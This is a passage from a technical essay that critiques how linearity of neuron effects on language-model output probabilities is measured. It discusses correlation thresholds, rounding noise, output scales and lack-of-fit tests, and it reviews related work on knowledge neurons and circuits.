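A correlation that passes the 0.95 threshold is therefore good evidence that raising the activation mostly moves the probability in one direction, without an abrupt jump. That is useful for rough estimates, but it is weak evidence that the slope is constant. The 2024 technical report provides stronger evidence of a constant slope, with roughly nine curves in ten passing a threshold of 0.99, than the later versions do with slightly higher shares at 0.95.

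Because the threshold is lenient, the shares of curves that pass it also do not show which of the competing interpretations is correct. Most curves would pass under any of these interpretations, and the strongly bent curves of a few influential neurons could pass too.

Many of the measured curves may still be almost straight, with correlations of 0.9999. But a count of how many exceed 0.95 doesn't distinguish those curves from ones just above the threshold.

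### The range of shifts

The correlation coefficient depends on how far the experimenter shifts the activation. If a curve bends gradually, halving the range of shifts roughly quarters the share of variation that a straight line leaves unexplained. A curve with r = 0.93 over ±2 would have an r of about 0.98 over ±1.

When measurements are noisy, a wider range of shifts can instead raise r, because the true changes get larger while the noise stays the same. According to documentation from Analyse-it, a maker of statistics software, r reflects the variation between subjects relative to the variation in the measurements, so the range chosen for a study can change it.

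Zhao and colleagues chose the range and the threshold from the measured correlations. That is fine for exploration, but their later count is a weak test because it used the same models. Fixing the range and threshold in advance and then counting on new models would be more convincing. Qwen2.5-7B, the one model that clearly departs from the pattern, came from such an extension to new models.

### The line through the origin

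Zhao and colleagues report the NEG, which is the slope of a line through the origin. They test linearity with a correlation, which measures how well the data fit a line with any intercept. When the shifts are symmetric around zero, the two lines have the same slope but can fit the data quite differently.

With an upward bend, most output shifts lie above the line through the origin. A free intercept lifts the line into the middle of the points and absorbs part of the bend. An engineer cannot use that intercept, because it would predict a change in probability for a shift of zero. The corresponding measure for the line through the origin leaves out the means:

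r₀ = Σ(δ × Δ) / √(Σδ² × ΣΔ²).

The quadratic curve that just reaches r = 0.95 has an r₀ of only 0.90. Zhao and colleagues could compute r₀ from their existing data to describe the accuracy of the slope they propose to use.

The free intercept does correct for rounding error in the unmodified run. Every output shift is a difference from that run, so an error in it moves all the points up or down together, which r₀ counts as a poor fit.

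### Averages and shares

In the experiments on range, Zhao and colleagues averaged the absolute values of r, so pure noise would still give an average above zero. For 21 points of random noise, the average absolute correlation is about 0.18, so a low average has to be compared with that value.

An average correlation also doesn't show how much neurons differ from one another. A mean of 0.95 could come from a thousand slightly nonlinear neurons that all score 0.95, or from 900 neurons at 0.999 and 100 at 0.51. In the second case, a straight line would fit those 100 neurons poorly.

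Counting the neurons above a threshold avoids this problem but creates another, because every neuron counts equally. If 92 out of 100 neurons pass with slopes of 0.001 and the other eight fail with slopes of 0.05, then 92% of the neurons count as linear, but they account for only 19% of the total slope. Someone who wanted to change the model's answer would choose among the eight that failed, because their slopes are 50 times larger.

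Plotting r against the size of the slope for every neuron would show whether this happens. The same 92% could result whether the failures are mostly neurons with tiny slopes or mostly neurons with large ones. If the slopes are tiny, noise is the likely cause and the failures matter little for control, but if they are large, the linear description fails for the neurons where it is needed most.

### Probability, logit or log-probability

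Zhao and colleagues calculate all their reported correlations using the probability of the correct token. Other experimenters often use logits, and language models are trained with a loss based on log-probability. A response can be exactly linear on one of these scales and curved on the others.

If the logit margin, ln(p / (1 − p)), rises by a constant k per unit of activation, the three scales have these slopes:

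| Output | Slope |
|---|---|
| Logit margin | k |
| Log-probability, ln p | k (1 − p) |
| Probability, p | k p (1 − p) |

When a token's logit rises and the other logits stay fixed, its log-probability has slope 1 − p and its probability p has slope p(1 − p), so neither rises at a constant rate. For an unlikely token, 1 − p is close to 1, so the log-probability rises in a nearly straight line and the probability grows almost exponentially. For a nearly certain token, both level off.

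A high r on one scale does not identify the scale on which the effect is linear. The exponential curve in the earlier table would be a straight line in log-probability, and the two logistic curves would be straight lines in the logit margin. Yet all three also meet the 0.95 threshold for linearity in probability.

Which output to use depends on the purpose. Errors in the probability matter when an answer needs to have a probability of 80%. The margin is better for studying how a neuron contributes to the computation, because it leaves out the known curvature of the softmax. A single raw logit suits neither purpose, because it does not account for the competing tokens.

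The choice would hardly change r for most neurons in a large model, but it would matter for neurons with large effects and for answers to which the model already assigns a probability near 1.

### Low correlations caused by noise

A curve can fail the test without bending at all. Suppose the true response is a straight line with slope b, and each measurement has an independent random error with variance s². If V is the variance of the activation shifts, then approximately

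r² = b²V / (b²V + s²).

For shifts in steps of 0.2, the variance V is 1.47 over ±2 and 34 over ±10. If noise lowers r to 0.30 over the narrow range, r for the same neuron should rise to about 0.83 over the wide one. Curvature has the opposite effect, lowering r as the range grows, so comparing r across ranges is a simple way to distinguish noise from curvature.

The formula fits the rise in r that Zhao and colleagues found for random Llama 2 neurons. They credit the larger number of points, but r rises because the range is wider. Adding points at the same signal strength makes r more stable without making it much higher.

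The noise probably comes from rounding. A language model has no measurement error in the usual sense, since running it twice on the same machine with the same settings normally gives the same result.

Moving an average Llama2-7B neuron's activation from −2 to 2 changes the output probability by about four millionths. For probabilities between 0.5 and 1, the gap between adjacent values in the 16-bit format is 120 times larger than that change.

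If the experimenters stored probabilities like 0.6 in this format, about 119 out of 120 such curves would look flat and could not pass, because the formula for r would divide zero by zero. The remaining curve would cross a boundary between two neighbouring numbers that the format can represent. It would show a single jump, for which r is at most 0.886, so it could not pass either.

In general, a perfectly straight response that covers D rounding steps over the range has a correlation of about

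r = √(1 − 1/D²).

A rounded straight line must span about 3.2 rounding steps for r to reach 0.95, and 7.1 steps to reach 0.99. With 16-bit probabilities between 0.5 and 1, reaching 0.95 would take a slope of about 0.0004, nearly 400 times the average in Llama2-7B. The average slope in BERT-base is 0.0035, which spans 29 steps and gives an r of 0.999. Rounding on this scale would greatly lower the correlations for random Llama neurons and barely change those for BERT, which is roughly the contrast in the technical report.

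Numbers with 32 bits are far more precise than those with 16, with steps of about 0.00000006 between 0.5 and 1. An average Llama2-7B curve would cover almost 70 of these steps, so rounding would barely affect its correlation. The later result, that 97% of random Llama2-7B curves pass at 0.95, is possible only if the experimenters recorded the probabilities with more than 16 bits.

Zhao and colleagues report that, for Llama2-70B, NeurGrad's estimated slopes differ from the measured ones by 2.1 billionths on average. Rounding probabilities to 32 bits alone would cause an average error of one to three billionths in a slope fitted over ±2. The match suggests that those runs used 32-bit numbers and had little other noise. The average error is 600 times larger for Llama2-7B, a model from the same family, so its results may be much noisier.

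The effect of rounding inside the network is harder to calculate. Just above 1, the steps of the 16-bit format are about 0.001. If a shift of 0.2 adds 0.002 to a residual stream entry of that size, the stored value moves by only two steps. Another 16-bit format, bfloat16, has steps eight times as large, so the same addition could disappear. Later layers amplify or dampen these errors, and storing the final probability in 32 bits does not remove them.

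### Could rounding explain the Qwen result?

Zhao and colleagues do not say which number format they used for Qwen2.5-7B, so we can only work out what it would take for rounding to make a third of its curves fail.

For 32-bit probabilities between 0.5 and 1, a straight line fails the correlation test if the size of its slope is below about 0.05 millionths. If the slopes follow a normal distribution around zero, a third of them would fall below that limit when their average size is about 0.09 millionths, roughly a twelfth of the average in Llama2-7B.

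Qwen has only about 1.5 times as many feed-forward neurons as Llama2-7B, so the number of neurons alone would not make the slopes that small. A difference in confidence could, because the slope of the probability contains the factor p(1 − p), which is 0.21 when the answer has a probability of 70% and 0.02 when it has a probability of 98%. If Qwen typically gave its answers a probability of 98% and Llama2-7B gave its answers 70%, the slopes would differ by a factor of about ten. With any additional rounding inside the network, a smaller difference in confidence would be enough.

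Rounding is therefore a plausible explanation, and for randomly chosen neurons it seems more likely than curvature. A third of all neurons in a large model are unlikely to have effects large enough for the softmax's curvature to matter. But their effects could be nonlinear in the layers before the softmax, and nobody seems to have published the measurements that would settle this.

Those measurements would be easy to make. Rerunning the Qwen curves in 64-bit arithmetic would remove nearly all the rounding error. If the share of passing curves then rose to the level of the other models, Qwen would no longer be an exception. The existing data are enough to check whether the failing curves have the smallest slopes, and whether their correlations improve over ±10. It would also help to use the logit margin as the output, since it does not flatten out when the model's top probability is near 1.

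### What analytical chemists use in place of r

Analytical chemists have argued about the same problem for decades. To measure how much lead a water sample contains, for example, they run samples with known amounts of lead and plot the instrument's signal against the concentration. If the points form a straight line, they can use that line to convert an unknown sample's signal into a concentration. For a long time, many laboratories reported a high r as proof that the relationship was linear.

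In *Is my calibration linear?* (1994), the Analytical Methods Committee of Britain's Royal Society of Chemistry discouraged using the correlation coefficient, r, to test for linearity. *Harmonized guidelines for single-laboratory validation of methods of analysis* (Thompson, Ellison and Wood, 2002), a technical report of the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, called the coefficient "misleading and inappropriate as a test for linearity" and said that laboratories should not use it. *Avoiding some common mistakes in straight line regression. Part 1* (Thompson and Miller, 2023) repeated the warning that r can come very close to 1 for plots that are clearly curved.

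A 2021 definition from IUPAC, the same international union, still lists the correlation coefficient r among the ways to express the linearity of a calibration, along with the standard error and the residual plot. The international rules for testing medicines, as Pharmaceutical Technology summarises them, also mention r, but they start with a visual inspection of the plot and require at least five concentrations. Reporting r next to a plot does little harm, but Zhao and colleagues use r alone to classify hundreds of thousands of curves that nobody will look at one by one.

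Several of the chemists' alternatives would work for neurons.

A residual is the measured value minus the value on the fitted line. If the line is adequate, positive and negative residuals should be mixed at random along the range. A bend produces long runs of the same sign, such as positive at both ends and negative in the middle. A computer can count these runs for every curve, so no one has to inspect thousands of plots. The check can detect a very slight bend when there is little noise, because it uses the order of the residuals as well as their size.

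**Lack-of-fit tests.** If a laboratory measures each concentration several times, the scatter among the repeats shows how large the random error is. The question is then whether the averages lie further from the line than this error can explain. The test statistic, which the University of Tartu sets out in its course on validating methods, is

F = mean square due to lack of fit / mean square due to random error.

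A large F in a lack-of-fit test means the line is the wrong model. NIST, the American standards institute, recommends this test even in an example where r² rounds to 100%, to see whether the model could still be improved.

Thompson and colleagues advise using at least six evenly spaced calibration standards, each measured at least twice and in random order. Random order keeps slow instrument drift from looking like curvature. They also warn that faults other than curvature can cause a poor fit, so a test of fit should always come with a residual plot.

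The test needs some adjustment for language models because repeated runs usually give identical results. The random error is then zero, so F is infinite and the test rejects every curve that is not perfectly straight, which includes all real response curves. The experimenter could replace random error with rounding error, estimated for example by comparing 32-bit with 64-bit runs. But a neuron's response curve can bend by more than the rounding error and still be straight enough for any practical use. The experimenter therefore has to decide, separately from the significance test, how large a deviation matters.

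Thompson and Miller suggest fitting a curve with a δ² term and checking whether it fits markedly better than a straight line. In an example from American Laboratory's *Statistics in Analytical Chemistry*, the added term has a p-value of 0.84, so random error could easily produce an apparent bend of that size, and the straight line is good enough.

Mandel's test makes the same comparison by measuring how far the leftover variance falls when the fit includes the extra term. Andrade and Gómez-Carracedo (2013), in *Notes on the use of Mandel's test to check for nonlinearity*, found the test unsuitable for routine calibrations with six concentrations and four repeats of each, because it could miss nonlinearity even when the two variances differ by 25%. This is less of a concern for neurons, because an experimenter can easily add points to a response curve. The coefficient of δ² also gives the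 size and direction of the bend, which r does not.

A straight line has the same slope below and above the original activation. The NEG cannot show a difference between the two slopes because it averages over both sides. In the PyTorch forum thread *About the sign of gradients from token probability w.r.t. intermediate activations*, K. Frank recommends symmetric differences for checking a gradient because they cancel out the second derivative. That cancellation removes the information most important for testing linearity. Fitting separate slopes to the negative and positive shifts keeps it. An S-shaped curve can still have equal slopes in both halves, so it also helps to compare the outer parts of the range with the middle.

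A researcher can fit the line on shifts within ±2 and use it to predict the output at ±4. This demanding test measures how far an engineer can rely on the slope, but a failure does not prove that the curve bends within ±2. Predicting held-out points within ±2 is easier, and it shows whether the line fits new points worse than the points used to fit it.

### A protocol for one invented response curve

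Suppose the unmodified model gives "Tokyo" a probability of 0.20, and an experimenter shifts one neuron's activation in nine steps. Before looking at the results, the experimenter decides to count the neuron as linear over ±2 if a straight line through the origin predicts every change in probability to within 10% of the actual change.

The experimenter first checks for noise by running the model in 32-bit and then in 64-bit arithmetic. The probabilities agree to six decimal places, so any change larger than a few millionths is a real effect. The fitted slope, or NEG, is 0.127.

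| Activation shift | Probability | Output shift | Straight-line prediction | Residual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0.048 | −0.152 | −0.254 | 0.102 |
| −1.5 | 0.070 | −0.130 | −0.191 | 0.061 |
| −1 | 0.101 | −0.099 | −0.127 | 0.028 |
| −0.5 | 0.144 | −0.056 | −0.064 | 0.007 |
| 0 | 0.200 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.272 | 0.072 | 0.064 | 0.008 |
| 1 | 0.357 | 0.157 | 0.127 | 0.030 |
| 1.5 | 0.454 | 0.254 | 0.191 | 0.063 |
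| 2 | 0.553 | 0.353 | 0.254 | 0.099 |

The correlation is 0.976, so the neuron would count as linear on this prompt by Zhao and colleagues' criterion. r₀ is 0.944 with the line forced through the origin.

The residuals show the problem. They are all positive except for the zero at the origin, and they grow towards both ends. At a shift of −2, the line predicts a fall of 0.254, but the probability falls by only 0.152, an error far outside the 10% limit.

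The probability rises by an average of 0.076 per unit of activation between −2 and 0, and by more than twice as much, 0.177, between 0 and 2. Adding a quadratic term gives the curve 0.127δ + 0.026δ² and removes more than 99% of the straight line's squared error. At the ends of the range, the quadratic term is 41% as large as the linear one.

The experimenter then runs the model at ±4. The line predicts probabilities of 0.71 and −0.31, the second of which is impossible, while the measured values are 0.86 and 0.01.

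The last step repeats the analysis on other output scales. In log-probability, r rises to 0.996. In the logit margin, the points lie exactly on a line with slope 0.8, and the predictions at ±4 are also correct. The softmax alone causes the curvature. The correlation meets the 0.95 threshold on all three scales, so the other tests are needed to identify the linear one.

The most useful result for controlling the probability is the range over which a straight line is accurate enough. A line with the gradient at the original activation, 0.128, predicts the change in probability to within about 10% for activation shifts of up to 0.4 in either direction, a fifth of the range over which the correlation test passed. For larger shifts, it is better to add 0.8 to the logit margin for each unit of activation and convert the result back into a probability.

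## What a linear effect says about how the model works

A response curve comes from an intervention, so it is evidence of cause and effect. If raising one activation by 1 increases the probability of "Tokyo" from 60% to 62% while the prompt stays the same, the change in activation caused the increase. The slope gives the size and direction of the effect. If the curve is straight, there is no threshold within the tested range at which the neuron starts or stops affecting the probability.

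An account of the mechanism must also explain what activates the neuron, what later layers do with its output, and why the answer depends on it. A neuron can have a perfectly straight response curve for "Tokyo" even if it plays no part in how the model retrieves the capital of Japan.

### The slope depends on the prompt and the token

Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that a neuron's NEG varies between prompts, which makes it hard to use for changing a general skill. Even the sign can vary, because the slope of a token's probability is that probability multiplied by the token's own logit change minus the average logit change, weighted by probability, across all tokens. Suppose a neuron raises the logit of "Tokyo" by 0.1 and the logit of "Kyoto" by 0.2 per unit of activation, and leaves all other logits alone. Increasing its activation slightly raises the probability of "Tokyo" when the average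 change is below 0.1, but lowers it when "Kyoto" is likely enough to push the average above 0.1.

| | Prompt A | Prompt B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "Tokyo" | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Probability of "Kyoto" | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Average logit change, weighted by probability | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Slope for "Tokyo" | +0.015 | −0.015 |

The neuron changes the logits in the same way on both prompts. On prompt B, the token it boosts most is the strongest competitor to "Tokyo", so "Tokyo" becomes less likely. Whether the neuron is "positive" or "negative" for "Tokyo" therefore depends on the prompt as much as on the neuron.

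Zhao and colleagues tested how much their slope-based classifiers depend on the prompt's wording. For PAWS, the paraphrase task, they wrote 12 versions of the prompt with different instructions, worked examples or answer words. They selected neurons on one version, used them on another, and divided their accuracy above chance by that of neurons selected on the second version itself. The ratio stayed near 1 when the instructions or examples changed, but dropped sharply when the answer words changed. This suggests the selected neurons are at least partly tied to particular answer words, not only to whether two sentences mean the same thing.

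### Opposite slopes for "yes" and "no"

PAWS is also the task on which the slopes for "yes" and "no" had a correlation of −0.9996, which is weak evidence of polarity because probabilities add up to 1. If "yes" and "no" are the only possible tokens, the slopes are

slope for "yes" = p_yes × p_no × (g_yes − g_no)

slope for "no" = −p_yes × p_no × (g_yes − g_no),

where g is the change in a token's logit per unit of activation. Take a neuron that raises the logit of "yes" by 0.5 and the logit of "no" by 0.4, when the probabilities are 60% and 40%. The slopes are +0.024 and −0.024. The neuron promotes both words, yet it appears to favour one and oppose the other.

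Neurons with random effects would produce almost the same correlation as the real ones. Suppose "yes" has a probability of 60%, "no" has 39% and a third token has 1%, and each neuron changes the three logits by independent random amounts with the same spread. The correlation between the slopes for "yes" and "no" is then −0.9993, or −0.9998 if the third token has only 0.5%, and the reported value lies between the two.

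The 3% of neurons whose slopes had the same sign also fit this explanation. When "yes" and "no" both become more likely, their combined gain equals the probability lost by all other tokens. If those other tokens have very little probability to begin with, both slopes must normally be small.

A better test of polarity would compare the logit changes after subtracting the average change over the vocabulary. For the random neurons above, the logit changes for "yes" and "no" are unrelated, and the subtraction barely affects this when the vocabulary is large. If the measured changes were still strongly opposed, the opposition would come from the model rather than from how probabilities are calculated.

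### Why almost every neuron has an effect

Suppose a neuron's only job is to promote the word "the". On a prompt where "Tokyo" has a probability of 60% and "the" has 5%, the neuron raises the logit of "the" by 0.5 per unit of activation. The slope for "Tokyo" is

0.6 × (0 − 0.05 × 0.5) = −0.015.

That is about four times the average gradient in BERT-base, although the neuron has no connection with Japan or its capital. In a smooth model, a neuron's slope would be exactly zero only if the neuron had no route to the output or its effects cancelled exactly. We should therefore expect most neurons to influence the output, as Zhao and colleagues found, and a nonzero slope is no evidence that a neuron stores a fact.

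Zhao and colleagues ranked all neurons in Llama2-7B by how well their slopes identified the right answer, divided the list into groups of 64, and built a separate classifier from each group. Accuracy declined only gradually down the list, and even the lowest-ranked groups did better than chance. The researchers conclude that skill neurons are broadly distributed and can substitute for one another. But a classifier can succeed with any slopes that differ systematically between right and wrong answers, whether or not the neurons help the model find the answer.

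The slope also combines the neuron's direct effect on the logit with its indirect effect through later layers. A logit slope of 0.1 could be a direct effect of 0.1 with no indirect effect, or a direct effect of 0.3 from which later layers subtract 0.2. The response curve can be straight in both cases, but the neuron is part of a larger mechanism only in the second. To tell the cases apart, an experimenter can shift the activation while holding the outputs of all later blocks at their original values, and compare the result with the ordinary response.

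### Activations that a neuron cannot produce

Shifts can take a BERT neuron below −0.17, roughly the minimum of GELU. For a neuron at the BERT-base average of −0.04, even the smallest downward shift, 0.2, gives −0.24. Nearly half of the neuron's response curve, all ten downward shifts within ±2, therefore comes from values that it cannot produce on any input. If the shifts went away from zero, as the signs of the slopes suggest, the same points appear in reverse order.

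Llama's gated neurons have no such lower limit, but each has its own usual range. Zhao and colleagues chose ±10 as their widest range because it covers most activations pooled across all neurons. An activation of 2 is well within that range, but it is far outside the usual range of a neuron that varies only between −0.1 and 0.2 on real text.

Activations that a neuron cannot produce can still give the next layer ordinary input. Later layers receive only the sum of all contributions, and other neurons may push the residual stream in the direction that this neuron cannot. A straight curve at these activations may therefore be good evidence that the later layers respond smoothly in that direction, but it is not evidence of how the model uses this neuron.

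Experimenters can avoid the problem by using activations from real prompts. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) test whether a neuron represents a year by running the model on "The year after 2023 is" and replacing the neuron's activation with its activation from "The year after 2000 is". If the neuron carries the year, the model should answer 2001. Researchers can't make a comparable prediction about the model's answer from a straight response curve.

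### Information a neuron encodes and information the model uses

A neuron encodes information if the information can be read from its activation. The model uses that information if its output depends on the information. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, showed that the two overlap but differ. Their "neurons" are the 768 numbers in a word's vector in multilingual BERT, not hidden units of a feed-forward block.

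They ranked these numbers by their relevance to grammatical attributes such as tense and gender, using three methods. One used the weights of a linear classifier. Another repeatedly added the number that most improved a classifier based on normal distributions. The simplest method, which needs no classifier, compared each number's average value for, say, past-tense and present-tense words.

The second method gave the best ranking for reading an attribute from a small set of numbers. Antverg and Belinkov then changed the top-ranked numbers and looked at the words the model predicted. They counted a change as a success only if the word stayed the same apart from the attribute, so when they changed tense, turning "makes" into "made" counted but turning it into "prepared" did not.

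The simple comparison of averages usually did best on this test. For English tense in layer 2, its success rate levelled off at 38% after 30 numbers. The ranking that had been best for reading small sets levelled off at 26% after 150. So being able to read tense from a number is a poor guide to whether the model relies on that number for tense.

The type of intervention also made a large difference. In the test on Spanish gender, setting 50 activations in layer 2 to zero caused errors in only 1% of predictions, and no prediction changed only in gender. Moving the same activations towards their average for the other gender caused errors in 49%, and 37% of all predictions changed only in gender. So if setting activations to zero has no effect, that is weak evidence that the model doesn't use them. However, the largest moves were eight times the difference between the averages, so they probably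 pushed the activations outside their natural range too.

Huang and colleagues found a similar gap for feed-forward neurons in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. They sampled 300 high-scoring descriptions, written by GPT-4, of what activates each neuron. The neurons activated on 64% of the test phrases that fitted their descriptions, and only half of the phrases that activated them fitted the descriptions. On most tasks, swapping the activations of neurons chosen by description rarely changed the answer as intended, and swapping those of random neurons did so about as often. They found no task on which a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in this way.

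Unlike a probe, the NEG doesn't test whether an activation carries information, only how the output responds to it. A neuron with the same activation on every prompt carries no information about which country the question is about, even if its slope is steep. Attribution patching estimates how much a neuron contributes to the difference in output between two prompts by multiplying its slope by the difference in its activation.

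Suppose one neuron has a slope of 0.02 for "Tokyo", but its activation is only 0.01 higher on a prompt about Japan than on one about France. It contributes about 0.0002 to the probability. Another neuron has a slope of 0.005, but its activation is 3 higher, so it contributes 0.015. The second neuron contributes 75 times as much, although a ranking by NEG would put it below the first.

### The dispute over knowledge neurons

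Dai and colleagues measured effects and also argued that the few neurons with the highest scores for a fact express knowledge of that fact. Niu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?*, call this interpretation "at best, an oversimplification".

They applied the same method to grammar in BERT and found one neuron for the singular words "this" and "that" and another for the plural words "these" and "those". The plural neuron appeared in the results for every combination of "these" or "those" with a noun. Setting it to zero made plural words less likely in general, including "several" and "both", which the search had not covered.

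Niu and colleagues conclude that the plural neuron reflects which words tend to occur together, not a rule of grammar, although by the usual standard these neurons would store grammatical number. Setting the plural neuron to zero also made "scattered" less likely. That word often appears before plural nouns, but it is not grammatically plural and can describe a singular noun, as in "scattered rioting".

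The number of neurons found also depends partly on the search method. The method keeps neurons that score at least 20% of the maximum on at least 70% of prompts, then raises or lowers the 70% threshold until two to five neurons remain. Finding so few neurons therefore doesn't show that the others contribute little.

Changing the neurons usually did not change the answer. In the grammar tests, setting them to zero altered at most 5.2% of the model's choices between the right and wrong forms. For facts, Niu and colleagues cite an earlier evaluation in which such edits succeeded between 1.66% and 47.86% of the time, depending on the model and dataset.

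This argument is weaker than it looks, because a neuron can hold relevant information without being able to reverse a confident answer alone. If an answer has a probability of 98% and an intervention reduces it by 29%, the average reduction that Dai and colleagues report, the answer still has a probability of about 70% and remains the top choice. The low rates do show that these few neurons are not the only place where the model holds the fact.

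Niu and colleagues' tests of meaning are more persuasive. They edited facts with ROME, which rewrites feed-forward weights, and the targeted answer changed more than 96% of the time. After they changed the capital of Canada to Rome in GPT-2 XL, the model completed "The capital of Canada is" with "Rome", but its output still gave Rome as the capital of Italy. After another edit, its recommendation was a lawyer for a toothache but a dentist for tooth pain. The edits succeeded much less often on reversed statements and synonyms than on the original wording.

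They conclude that feed-forward layers hold "token expression patterns" rather than knowledge. The reversed-statement test assumes that the unedited model connects the two directions, which it may not. The synonym test is stronger evidence, and it is directly relevant to linear neurons because a slope measures how a neuron affects one token after one wording. Even a perfect set of slopes therefore cannot show that the model would treat "tooth pain" the same way as "toothache".

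### Later evidence for and against storage

Later work has mostly revised the idea of knowledge neurons without abandoning it. *Knowledge Localization* (2024) starts from this idea but notes that several neurons can encode the same fact redundantly and that one neuron can have different meanings in different contexts. *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026), a philosophical paper, describes knowledge neurons as "local points of causal exposure" in a distributed structure. On this view, intervening on one neuron reveals part of the structure, but the fact is not located in that neuron.

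*Darkness Visible* (Balogh, 2026) argues that such neurons in the last layer of GPT-2 Small don't store facts. Balogh repeated Dai and colleagues' method on 20 factual prompts and kept the 20 highest-scoring neurons for each. Eight neurons were in the top 20 for at least 16 of the prompts. If neurons stored separate facts, such as a capital city and a chemical symbol, the method should pick different neurons for different prompts. Balogh concludes that the method measures influence rather than storage, and that these neurons adjust predictions that attention has already supplied.

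Setting the 20 neurons to zero raised the probability of the right answer by 8 percentage points on average, which looks like strong evidence against storage. The increase is also puzzling, because a neuron's score is roughly the drop in probability when that neuron alone is set to zero, so removing high-scoring neurons should lower the probability. Either the top 20 included neurons with large negative scores, or their effects did not add up when Balogh removed them together. Balogh leaves open whether the conclusion applies to BERT, and a model's last layer is an unlikely place for stored facts anyway.

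The best evidence that single neurons can have specific roles comes from Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*. They looked for neurons that identify a person or place, whatever the question about it. For each of 200 well-known entities, they ran prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump" and recorded activations at the end of the name. They expressed each activation as a number of standard deviations from the neuron's mean on 399 unrelated prompts, then ranked neurons by

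score = (average over the entity's prompts)² / standard deviation over those prompts.

A high score means the neuron responds strongly and consistently to the entity. The ranking does not use slopes, so the later interventions are a separate test. In Qwen2.5-7B, 99% of the top neurons were in the first six layers.

Multiplying the top neuron for Barack Obama by −3 reduced the model's recall of facts about him from 1.0 to 0.12 on a normalised measure, while its recall of facts about Donald Trump stayed at 0.996. For 131 of the 200 entities, suppressing one neuron substantially reduced recall of facts about that entity specifically.

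Yona and colleagues also tested whether activating one neuron could replace an entity's name in a question. They changed the name to "X", as in "Who is the spouse of X?", gave X the average vector of many entities, and set the neuron for the original entity to an active value. On 109 questions that the model could answer when given the name, the right answer was among its top five tokens 63.3% of the time. The rate was 1.8% when they activated a neuron for a different entity.

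The control with the wrong neuron makes this much stronger evidence than a slope, because any neuron can change a probability, but only one with the right content should produce facts about Obama. However, a factor of −3 takes the neuron outside its usual range, Yona and colleagues chose the activation strength separately for each entity, and the effects were weaker and less consistent in the other six models.

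The neurons also seem to identify the entity rather than store each fact about it, since one neuron affects several different answers. Later layers would still have to supply the name of Obama's spouse. The clearest results come from the base version of Qwen2.5-7B, whose instruction-tuned version has by far the lowest share of linear neurons in Zhao and colleagues' count. Being linear and having a specific role are different properties, and neither is a good sign of the other.

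### From linear scores to tested circuits

Linear approximations can still help find mechanisms if a separate experiment checks the result. Arora and colleagues use them to search for circuits, which are small sets of neurons and connections that produce a particular behaviour. Their main test case is subject-verb agreement in Llama 3.1 8B.

They score each neuron with the attribution patching formula, but take the gradient from their linearised model. This gradient differs from the true one because the linearised model holds some factors fixed. For SiLU at an input of −1, the slope is 0.27 with its sigmoid factor held fixed and 0.07 in the real function.

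Halving the gradient at a product keeps the total credit correct. If the two inputs to a gated neuron are 2 and 3, their product is 6. Multiplying each input by its ordinary gradient gives 6 for each, or 12 in total. Halving the gradients gives each input 3, so the credits add up to 6. This makes the scores useful for dividing credit, but it also means they are not measured causal effects.

Arora and colleagues therefore test the circuits in the original model, with every nonlinearity working normally. They take the highest-scoring neurons from 300 training pairs and test them on 40 new pairs, using two measures:

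faithfulness = (circuit only − no neurons) / (full model − no neurons)

completeness = (all but the circuit − no neurons) / (full model − no neurons).

Each term is the average lead of the right verb's logit over the wrong one's, and "removing" a neuron means replacing its actual activation with its average. Suppose the lead is 4 in the full model and 1 with all neurons removed. If keeping only the circuit gives a lead of 3.7, faithfulness is 0.9. If removing only the circuit leaves a lead of 1.3, completeness is 0.1. A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. Completeness is necessary because even when a circuit is enough to produce the behaviour, other neurons can sometimes produce it too, for instance through self-repair.

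About 200 neurons scored close to perfect on both measures. The model has 458,752 feed-forward neurons, and the search treats each one separately at every position in the text. The frozen gradient found better circuits with one backward pass than integrated gradients did with ten.

Arora and colleagues' result is compatible with Zhao and colleagues' finding that influence is spread over nearly all neurons, because the two experiments measure different things. Zhao and colleagues add up the sizes of slopes, so a neuron counts even if its activation never changes or another neuron cancels its effect. Arora and colleagues replace neurons' activations with their averages, so removing neurons that hardly vary, or whose variations cancel out, makes little or no difference. Almost every neuron can therefore have a nonzero slope even though a few hundred are enough for grammatical agreement. Facts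 may also involve more neurons than grammar does.

The ablation test checks much of what a linear score does not. It changes nearly all neurons at once, so large errors from curvature or interactions would probably result in low faithfulness. It also uses new sentences and average activations, which are more natural than a shift of −2. But the test leaves attention intact, so the 200 neurons account only for the contribution of the feed-forward neurons, not the whole computation. The sentences also follow simple templates, and errors in opposite directions can cancel when averaged over examples.

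Arora and colleagues also searched for connections between neurons, comparing one neuron's total effect on another with its direct effect, which leaves out paths through the feed-forward layers in between. Circuits built from direct effects were more faithful, reaching over 80% with about 100,000 connections. Total effects count the same influence again at each step along a chain, so they are less suited to showing which neuron acts on which.

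### Neurons for the steps of a question

The most informative test uses questions such as "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" To answer, a model might first work out that Dallas is in Texas and then recall that the capital of Texas is Austin. Arora and colleagues traced how the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B processes this question and found 257 neurons with high scores. Using automatically written descriptions of the neurons, they selected 23 by hand and sorted them into six groups, including "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

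They then multiplied the activations in each group by a common factor between −4 and 4. This changed the model's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the "Texas" neurons made the model name the capital of a different state, as expected if these neurons carry the intermediate step. The kind of wrong answer shows what each group contributes, while the probability of "Austin" alone wouldn't distinguish the groups, because suppressing "say a capital" or "say Austin" would lower it too.

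One neuron in the "say a capital" group had a consistent role across all 50 questions. In most cases, varying its activation between zero and twice its original value could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, for example from "Austin" to "Texas". Huang and colleagues had not found this sort of single-neuron effect in GPT-2 XL. They chose neurons by their descriptions, while Arora and colleagues chose them by their estimated effect on the answer, which is probably a better way to find neurons with such effects.

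The evidence for the groups is less systematic. It comes from one worked example, in which the experimenters chose which neurons to include and picked one factor for each group from a wide range. Testing random groups of 23 neurons with equally high scores would show how much the choice of groups matters.

### Evidence that would support a claim about mechanism

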